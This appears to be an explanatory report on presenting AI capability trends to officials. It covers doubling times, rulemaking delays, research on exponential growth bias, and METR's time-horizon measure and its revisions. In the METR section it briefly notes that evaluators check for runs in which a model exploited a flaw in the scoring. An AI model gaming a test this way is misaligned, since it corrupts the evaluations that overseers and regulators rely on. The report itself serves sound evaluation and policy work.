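# Communicating AI Capability Trends to Government Officials

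## Snapshots, trends and the time it takes to make a rule

Officials who write rules for artificial intelligence depend on evaluators, which are companies, research organisations and government institutes that test AI models on sets of tasks and publish the scores. An evaluator can give officials a snapshot, which is one model's test results at one date, or a capability trend, which is the change in a measured capability across successive models, plotted against their release dates. In 2025 and 2026 several evaluators presented trends to governments, often as a doubling time, the number of months a growing quantity takes to double. They did so mainly because a law takes years to make, while any one model's test results go out of date within months.

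The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text came out in July 2024. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sifts CVs or assesses loan applications, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission moved to postpone them (Euronews, 2025). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The whole Act will not apply until the later date, about seven years after the proposal.

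Drafting accounts for only part of those seven years. Legislators blamed late technical standards and late national supervision in the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. The amendment was published in the EU's Official Journal eight months after it was proposed and nine days before the deadline it replaced.

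The time US agencies take to make a rule varies widely. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules from four agencies. They took just over four years on average from initiation to final rule, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. Securities rules averaged just over a year, transport rules just over three, environmental rules five and a half, and food and drug rules seven. GAO warned that the sample does not represent all agencies, and the starting dates were the agencies' own best estimates. For most of the rules, at least half the time had passed before the public saw a proposal, so the evidence an agency gathers at the outset can be years old when the rule takes effect. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) puts the average for workplace safety standards from 1981 to 2010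 at more than seven years. Agencies can move faster in emergencies. They may skip the proposal stage if they have good cause, and GAO later counted 55 rules expedited in response to COVID-19.

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, are overtaken within weeks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's published table, eleven models set a new record between 31 March 2025 and 9 June 2026, or about one every six weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median lead of about seven weeks since then. At the recent pace, more than thirty models would set new records during a four-year rulemaking. Five did so in the eight months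 it took to amend the AI Act.

An official who waits for settled evidence may regulate too late, but one who acts early may regulate the wrong thing. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Trends can partly help because they give the official some idea of what models will be able to do when the rule takes effect.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a capability stands at H0 today and doubles every D months. After t months it will stand at

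H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

The exponent t/D is just the number of doublings. Putting t = 12 gives the yearly multiple:

2^(12/D)

Often the official wants a date instead. A threshold is a level of capability, or a rate of progress, at which some decision or duty falls due. To find when the capability reaches a threshold T, set H(t) equal to T and solve for t:

t = D × log2(T/H0)

Here log2(T/H0) is the number of doublings still to go. Using these formulas for a future date is an extrapolation, which assumes that the fitted trend continues beyond the data.

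The measure officials most often see in this form is the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a human, that METR estimates a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Published doubling times differ. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, gives about seven months over the long run and perhaps 3.5 months since 2024. The website Globaia, plotting METR's data as of April 2026, puts it at 129 days since 2023, a little over four months.

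Now take an agency that begins a 36-month rulemaking when the best model has a time horizon of one hour.

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 hours | 102 hours | 1,024 hours |

If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every seven months, then by the time a rule that takes three years is finished, models will be able to do a task that takes a person most of a working week. If it doubles every four months, they will be able to do about three months of full-time work, and if it doubles every 3.6 months, about half a year, so the rule would face a different policy problem in each case. The difference between 4 and 3.6 months is only twelve days, but it doubles the final task length because a tenth doubling fits into the three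 years.

Errors in the doubling time, D, affect projected dates less than projected multiples, because the time to reach a threshold is proportional to D. A 10% error in D therefore produces a 10% error in the waiting time. Going from a one-hour to a 40-hour task takes 37 months at the slowest of the three rates, 21 at the middle one and 19 at the fastest. Errors in the starting value matter even less. Fox remarks that it hardly matters whether the leading model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and by the formula, at a seven-month doubling time, the difference moves any crossing date by about three months. This is a good reason to follow Fox's advice that policymakers watch the slope more than the current value.

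Unclear units can mislead officials as much as a wrong doubling time. Starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Fox projects that models will reach "week-long" tasks in 2028, month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long tasks by 2031. Those dates match a seven-month doubling time if a week means all 168 hours. But time horizons measure working time, and at the same rate models would reach a 40-hour week in early 2027. An official who reads "week-long" as a working week would therefore expect these tasks more than a year too late.

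The choice of axis also changes how a trend looks. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. If the table were drawn as a chart 16 centimetres tall, with 512 hours at the top of a linear axis, the four-month curve would reach a quarter of a centimetre after one year, two centimetres after two years and the full 16 after three. Growth would look almost flat at first and then sudden. The seven-month curve would end about a centimetre above the bottom, and the 3.6-month curve would need a chart twice as tall.

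On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up the same height, so all three curves become straight lines. With the top of the axis at 1,024 hours, they end at about 8, 14 and 16 centimetres. Analysts like this axis because a change in the doubling time shows up as a bend, but the two upper lines end close together even though they are 512 hours of work apart. Fox prints the METR data both ways, which seems right for readers who need to see both the size of the change and its steadiness.

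Some measures don't need a logarithmic axis. Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line on an ordinary scale, by 14 points a year. Officials can extend the trend by adding 14 points for each year, but they should not convert it into percentages or doublings, because ECI points, unlike hours, don't count an amount of anything.

### Risen, still rising, rising faster

An official who hears that "AI is improving exponentially" may conclude that capabilities have risen, that they will keep rising at the same rate, or that the rate itself is rising. Evidence for one of these conclusions does not establish the others.

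A claim that capabilities have risen is about the past, and supporting it requires at least two snapshots from the same test under comparable conditions. The snapshots must be far enough apart that the difference exceeds the measurement error, and the best models must not have nearly solved the test already. On the ECI, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 121 to 130. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, with an interval of 159 to 166. The rise is clear because the two intervals are far apart. But Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record, set seven weeks earlier by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by less than a point, and those two models' intervals almost coincide. A run of "new best model" headlines is therefore weak evidence that capabilities rose over any given month or two.

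No current test can confirm that capabilities will keep rising at the same rate. An evaluator can offer a record of how well the same method predicted results that weren't used to fit it, and a reason to expect that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it. Without these, a trend that closely fits past data can still produce a badly wrong forecast. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) calculated that the major laboratories released a flagship model every 38 days in 2023, 29 days in 2024, 14 days in 2025 and 8 days so far in 2026. Extending that trend gives a new frontier model every day by 2029, a projection Segreto warns against trusting. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean that capabilities are improving faster.

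Lawmakers have already relied on a trend continuing. The AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such thresholds assume capability comes mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Caputo argued that developers were turning to "reasoning" models, which improve by computing more while they answer, and that laws based on the older trend could be outdated when they took effect. The warning about relying on one trend is sound, but its premise, that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", was also a claim about a trend and needs as much scrutiny as a claim that the trend will continue. It rested largely on a few months of reports about disappointing training runs, and Caputo noted that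 others disagreed.

To show that the growth rate is rising, an evaluator has to show that the doubling time is getting shorter. A steepening curve on a linear axis is not enough, since growth with a constant doubling time also steepens. The most careful test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each of four capability measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data only, scored its predictions of later data (chiefly over the next six months), then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also tested versions of the data that filled in the days between releases, so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

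Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, an index from a machine-learning coding test called WeirdML V2, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Two straight lines best described the other three measures, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and climbing two to three times as fast as the line for other models. This is stronger evidence that the rate rose around 2024 than that it keeps rising, although several continuously steepening curves also predicted well and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The three measures also draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because computers can check answers automatically.

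Fox's explainer covers all three claims in about a page, hedging each one, and the shifts between them are easy to miss. The projected dates fit the seven-month doubling time. A few lines later, the passage on acceleration gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move Fox's "week-long" tasks from 2028 to early 2027. A busy reader could take the dates from the slower rate and the sense of urgency from the faster one.

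### The case for snapshots

Snapshots are still useful. A snapshot describes an existing model, so anyone with access to that model can rerun the test and check the result, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2029 until 2029. Many official decisions also concern a single model, such as whether a department should buy it, whether a regulator should demand safeguards before its release, or whether it falls under a particular duty. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can decide that an individual model has "high-impact capabilities" and so carries systemic risk. Such a decision should rest on test results for that model rather than on the industry's average pace of progress.

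A frontier trend can mislead officials about a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and it scored 162 on the ECI. A day later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about eleven months of frontier progress, so an official who judged the DeepSeek model from the trend line would have badly overrated it.

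A snapshot of a leading model's results may no longer describe the frontier after seven weeks, but it still describes that model, which people may go on using for years. Drafters go wrong when they take today's best score as a guide to what a rule will have to deal with in three years. For that they need a trend or a clause that lets someone revise the threshold later, and preferably both. Better trend analysis will not make up for a poor test, because every point on the trend line is a snapshot.

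## What experiments show about how people read exponential growth

An official who sees a capability trend has to judge where it leads, and people usually guess too low when a quantity keeps doubling. Psychologists have studied this error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s, and the COVID-19 pandemic prompted a burst of experiments on how to present growth to reduce it.

### Underestimating a growing series

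Much of this research goes back to Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). In experiments of this type, people see a short run of numbers and estimate a later one. If the numbers are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, for example, the same exponential curve reaches 22,026 five steps later, but people's estimates are far lower.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

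α × e^(βb)

α stands for a general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) puts α at 1 or slightly above and β typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the model gives about 400 for the series above instead of 22,026. A β of 0.2 is equivalent to stretching the doubling time fivefold, so a reader who made this error would treat a seven-month doubling time as one of almost three years.

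Seeing more data did not improve people's estimates. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same curves as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the exponential. But β stayed near zero in every group and only α rose. A few widely spaced numbers made the students feel that the answer would be large, but did not make them more sensitive to the rate of growth. Wagenaar and Timmers had earlier found that people do better with tables than with graphs. People do better still with falling quantities. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), about a quarter of those who saw falling series as numbers gave the statistically correct answer.

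Jones (1984) objected in *Perception of inflation* that none of the low answers was wrong, because participants hadn't been told that the series were exponential, and many different curves pass through five numbers. Jones thought people were extending the simplest curve that bends upwards, a quadratic. Gideon Keren had already run a version that stated the rule. Canadian participants read four yearly prices, rising from $0.61 to $3.00, and were told that inflation was 70% a year and would stay there. The correct price 13 years later is $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70, much closer to the $55 or so that a quadratic gives. Israeli participants, who had lived through high inflation, gave answers above the quadratic.

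Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the underestimation was well documented and only the mental process behind it was unclear. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complained that researchers had kept citing it for decades. The evidence for the bias does not depend on that study, since Keren's participants knew the growth rate and were still off by a factor of more than a hundred. But Jones's point applies to AI trends, because nobody knows the true rule behind them. Epoch AI, for example, had to try eight candidate curves. An evaluator who wants officials to read a chart as exponential has to say so and give reasons.

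### Doubling times and dates

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports the most useful experiment for anyone writing a trend claim. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Without countermeasures, cases would reach about a million in 30 days. The students estimated the benefit of slowing the spread, without a calculator. Schonger and Sele randomly varied whether the students read a daily growth rate or the equivalent doubling time, and whether they estimated the cases avoided or the time gained.

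| Information given | Quantity to estimate | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth falls from 26% to 9% | Cases avoided in 30 days | About 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time rises from 3 to 8 days | Cases avoided in 30 days | About 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily growth falls from 26% to 9% | Days gained before 1 million cases | About 50 | 60 | 44% |
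| Doubling time rises from 3 to 8 days | Days gained before 1 million cases | About 50 | 50 | 36% |

Asking about time made a much larger difference than giving doubling times. Using doubling times instead of growth rates raised the median estimate of cases avoided almost tenfold, but the estimate was still less than a tenth of the right answer, and the drop from 94% to 87% could be due to chance. Doubling times helped more on the simpler question of how many cases there would be without countermeasures. The share of students who guessed too low on that question was 90% with the growth rate and 67% with the doubling time.

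The 36% in the last row means that the students no longer leaned towards underestimating, though individual students could still be wrong. Schonger and Sele counted everyone below the true value as biased, so a group whose guesses scattered evenly around the truth would score about 50%. Someone can also estimate a date well and still have little idea of how large the quantity will be by then. But an official who wants to know when a threshold will be crossed needs the date, and an error in the doubling time affects the date less than the quantity.

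Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. When Schonger and Sele asked how well other participants would predict the number of cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said that others would guess too low, though most of those who said this had already guessed too low themselves.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had more success with a correction in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, which reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, forming nearly a straight line, and underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did.

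In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences warning that people forget how the spread speeds up and stating that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates became more accurate and their support for social distancing rose. But the other half read neither, so the effect of the warning can't be separated from the effect of the doubling time.

In the third study, which had a cleaner design, all participants were told the current case count and that cases doubled every three days. They then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead (five doublings). Half of them first had to estimate the number at four intermediate points, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they also supported distancing more. The statistical evidence is much weaker for the difference in support (p = 0.024) than for the difference in estimates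 (p < 0.0001).

Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that going step by step made no difference. The results probably differ because Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to infer the growth from the numbers, and repeated the same wrong multiplier at each step. Lammers and colleagues supplied the doubling time and matched the steps to it, so participants only had to double the last figure each time. This favours presenting a doubling time followed by the intermediate values, rather than a doubling time alone.

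### Linear and logarithmic charts

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,074 US residents saw the same curve of COVID-19 deaths, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and then said in which of two successive periods deaths had increased more. The regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. For a made-up infection, where participants could not rely on the news, the figures were 92% and 10%.

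The linear group also forecast better. Romano and colleagues asked participants to predict the death toll a week later and compared the answers with a standard statistical forecast. About 41% of the linear group fell within the forecast's 95% interval, against 30% of the logarithmic group, whose guesses tended to be higher. Romano and colleagues conclude that the media and policymakers should use a linear scale by default.

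They also report that the scale changed people's policy preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. None of the policy answers differed significantly between the two groups until the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well participants had understood the graphs. Since the scale affects understanding, adjusting for understanding can create a difference that random assignment would not have produced. A Canadian experiment, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases* (2020), found that the choice of axis did not affect how strongly people supported confinement.

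Other researchers have found an advantage for the logarithmic axis. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people, the logarithmic axis brought predictions close to the true values when cases grew by around 31% per time step. Changing the range of the vertical axis did not make predictions worse. These results make sense if people are good at continuing straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that their 521 participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias.

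The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differed. Romano and colleagues asked how much had been added, which a reader can see directly only on a linear axis. Their logarithmic curve was also flattening by mid-April 2020, and some readers may have mistaken the bend for a plateau. Participants in the 122-person experiment had to judge where steady growth was heading, which on a logarithmic axis only requires extending a straight line. So a logarithmic chart is better for showing officials whether a trend is holding, and a linear one is better for showing them the size of the change. An evaluator with room for only one chart should probably make it linear and give the doubling time in words.

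### How officials read data

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid online participants. Officials have more practice with data, but they also have positions to defend. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Each had to decide which of two conclusions a small table of results supported. A quick glance at one row or column led to the wrong answer. Everyone saw the same figures, but for some they described a skin cream and for others an increase in the minimum wage.

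When the table was about a skin cream, 65% of staff read it correctly. When it was about the minimum wage, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Staff also did worse when the data went against their own views. Compared with neutral colleagues, those most in favour of equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly when it showed the minimum wage hurting the poor, and those most in favour of income differences were 7.2 points less likely when it showed the poor gaining. These effects are smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics, so a politically charged subject seems to make people careless even when they have no strong view. Economists were more accurate overall, but the topic affected them just as much.

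Banuri and colleagues then had 81 of the department's economists answer once alone and again in pairs. Accuracy rose by 12% after discussion, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the problem a second time. The main survey also found a bias from wording. When staff read how many people a risky medical treatment might save, 22% chose it, compared with 65% when they read how many might die. Economists were as susceptible to this bias in pairs as they were alone.

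Giving officials more evidence may strengthen their bias. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave 954 Danish politicians figures on two suppliers of a public service and asked which performed better. The figures allowed only one correct answer. The researchers expected politicians to rely less on their existing attitudes as they received more evidence, but the extra information made them rely on those attitudes more, according to the summary by PoliSciData, a website for political science textbooks. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, rehabilitation after surgery and road maintenance, and largely the same results among ordinary voters.

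This is a reason for evaluators not to pile up benchmarks in a briefing. Five rising charts are unlikely to persuade an official who already thinks AI progress is hype, and an official who is already alarmed may not check whether the five are independent. The experiments of Banuri and colleagues support having officials work through the figures together, at least when the question has a right answer.

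### From epidemics to AI

None of the experiments described here used a chart of AI capabilities, so applying them to AI trends takes some judgement. An epidemic grows because each infected person infects others, and health authorities count new cases every day. No comparably simple mechanism drives AI capabilities, and a new record-setting model adds a data point only every few weeks. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, warns that small uncertainties in the early data grow as the epidemic does, and an AI trend starts with larger uncertainties.

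In the experiments by Schonger and Sele and by Lammers and colleagues, participants also received the growth rate as a fact. Officials receive an estimate, and estimates of the same trend can differ by a factor of nearly two, so officials can overestimate growth as well as underestimate it. Correcting their arithmetic does not tell them whether the trend will last. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues told participants that US cases were "doubling every three days", which encourages readers to assume that the pace will continue. By the third week of April, the death counts that Romano and colleagues give imply a doubling time of about fifteen days. Deaths lag behind cases and are a different measure, but anyone who had kept doubling the case count every three days would have greatly overestimated it by then.

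Evaluators therefore need to state how uncertain a doubling time is, though some may fear losing credibility. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than numbers. This favours a numerical range, such as "four to seven months", over a phrase like "there is some uncertainty". However, the experiments tested claims about existing facts, and readers may treat a range around a forecast differently.

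People do better when they don't have to multiply, and this is probably the finding that transfers best. Participants in the Swiss study had no calculator, but an evaluator can calculate the expected date and the values along the way and print them, so that officials don't have to work them out from a growth rate. This holds for any quantity that doubles, whether infections or hours of work. It helps less with the ECI, whose straight line most people can extend without help, though they may not know what another 14 points would mean.

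## METR's time horizon and its doubling time

Most of the doubling times that officials hear come from a single graph. METR published the first version in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which reported that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, METR's figure was about 3.6 months. The two figures cover different years and different tasks, so they don't show that progress became twice as fast in those twenty months.

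### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has full instructions and a result that a computer can score. The original collection had 170 tasks. An enlarged version in January 2026 had 228, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results. But they start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task means two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

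If several people finish a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times as the task's length. A task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task, since 2 is the square root of 1 × 4. The ordinary average would be 2.5 hours, and Kwa estimates that using it throughout would increase task lengths by about a quarter. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, it usually relies on a researcher's estimate of the length.

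Models then attempt each task, typically six to eight times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and staff check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. For a task that takes people a time t, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls off. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so each doubling of task length moves the model the same distance along it. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the result.

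Turning the formula round gives the length of task at which the model succeeds with any other probability:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 goes through all three points. At 15 minutes, t/h is 0.25 and p is 1/1.25, or 80%. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a shallower curve (β = 0.5), the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be under four minutes.

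Real models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of roughly an hour and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. An official who needs to know what a department could rely on should ask for the 80% figure, although METR can't measure it independently because it calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

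A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every task of that length. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Fitting the trend

To get a doubling time, METR plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. It uses only models that were the best available when they came out. With just two models, the calculation would be

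D = months between releases / log2(H2/H1)

where H1 and H2 are their horizons. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, and METR's January 2026 estimates for them are 60 and 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Two points make a fragile estimate, however. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 lay at either end of METR's confidence interval, the same sum would give 2.5 or 6 months. Fitting a line through eleven frontier models, as METR did that January, evens out some of this error.

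The doubling time doesn't depend on getting the human times exactly right. If METR's testers were slow and every horizon came out twice as long as it should, H2/H1 and D would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, confirmed this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months, it would shift the date when the horizon reaches any given length by about five months.

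An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. It could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether this happened. Kwa argues that such an error would hardly affect the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But Kwa also passes on a warning from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

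The doublings may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's January 2026 estimates, about half the doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall in that 2-to-30-minute range. The choice of unit may thus explain some of the speed measured since 2023, but it can't explain the most recent gains, which are all above 30 minutes.

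### From seven months to 3.6

The long-run doubling time remained roughly seven months after the 2025 models were added, and METR described their rate of improvement as consistent with the historical trend. Kwa noted, however, that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Both can be true because a few fast months at the end have little effect on a trend line that starts in 2019.

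In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR published doubling times for three periods, with 95% confidence intervals for most of them.

| Models released since | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
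|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Officials who heard "seven months" in 2025 and "4.3 months" in early 2026 heard the top-left and middle-right figures in this table. The drop between them is 65 days. Leaving out models from before 2023 accounts for about 31 of those days, and the new version accounts for the other 34. None of the drop came from models released after the first set of estimates. The long-run figure in the right-hand column is not fully independent of the original estimates, because METR reused them for its oldest models instead of rerunning those models.

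Most of those 34 days came from the new tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering estimates for earlier models and raising them for later ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend. Random variation between runs also had some effect, and METR fitted fewer models the second time. The change of software mattered little. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

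The starting year affects the estimated growth rate more than the revision did, so a doubling time given to an official without its starting year is close to meaningless. In the January 2026 version, time horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, about sevenfold a year since 2023 and 17-fold a year since 2024. The 17-fold figure is based on the shortest record, and METR gave no confidence interval for it.

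Even METR describes such figures imprecisely. It called progress since 2023 "20% more rapid" under the new version, but the doubling time is about 20% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year. It also rounds 196 days to seven months, when six and a half would be closer. Over a three-year rulemaking, that rounding lowers the projected growth from 48-fold to 35-fold.

In March 2026, METR revised its estimates again, without adding tasks or models. It had been fitting its curves with a penalty on large values of β, a form of a common statistical technique called regularisation, and concluded that this was a mistake. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, lowered those of the weakest, and lowered 80% horizons generally. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, equivalent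 to about six weeks of progress at January's rate. The doubling time barely changed. Globaia's figure of 129 days, which reflects newer models as well as the correction, is two days shorter than January's.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier versions, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement. The new estimate is about three weeks shorter than January's 4.3 months, but it reflects both new models and new tasks. In January, the new version alone had shortened the estimate for models since 2023 by five weeks. The two estimates therefore can't show on their own that progress sped up during 2026, but they do show that it didn't slow down much, which is probably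 more useful for a legislator to know.

### Wider intervals at the top of the range

Each new frontier model is harder to measure than the last, because fewer tasks remain that it can't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to one half.

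| Model | Version | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

METR added long tasks to its collection in January, which considerably narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5. A week after METR published the new version, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose interval was wide again. The top of that interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the collection, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from observed performance on tasks that long.

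The estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private lowers it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the high scores on the public tasks are genuine, and Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning problems, of a kind the model is generally good at. Fitting other curve shapes lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR's rough correction for noise in the task lengths would take about 30% off, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

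In one of METR's checks, a strictly better record oddly produced a shorter horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve stretches further to the right. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

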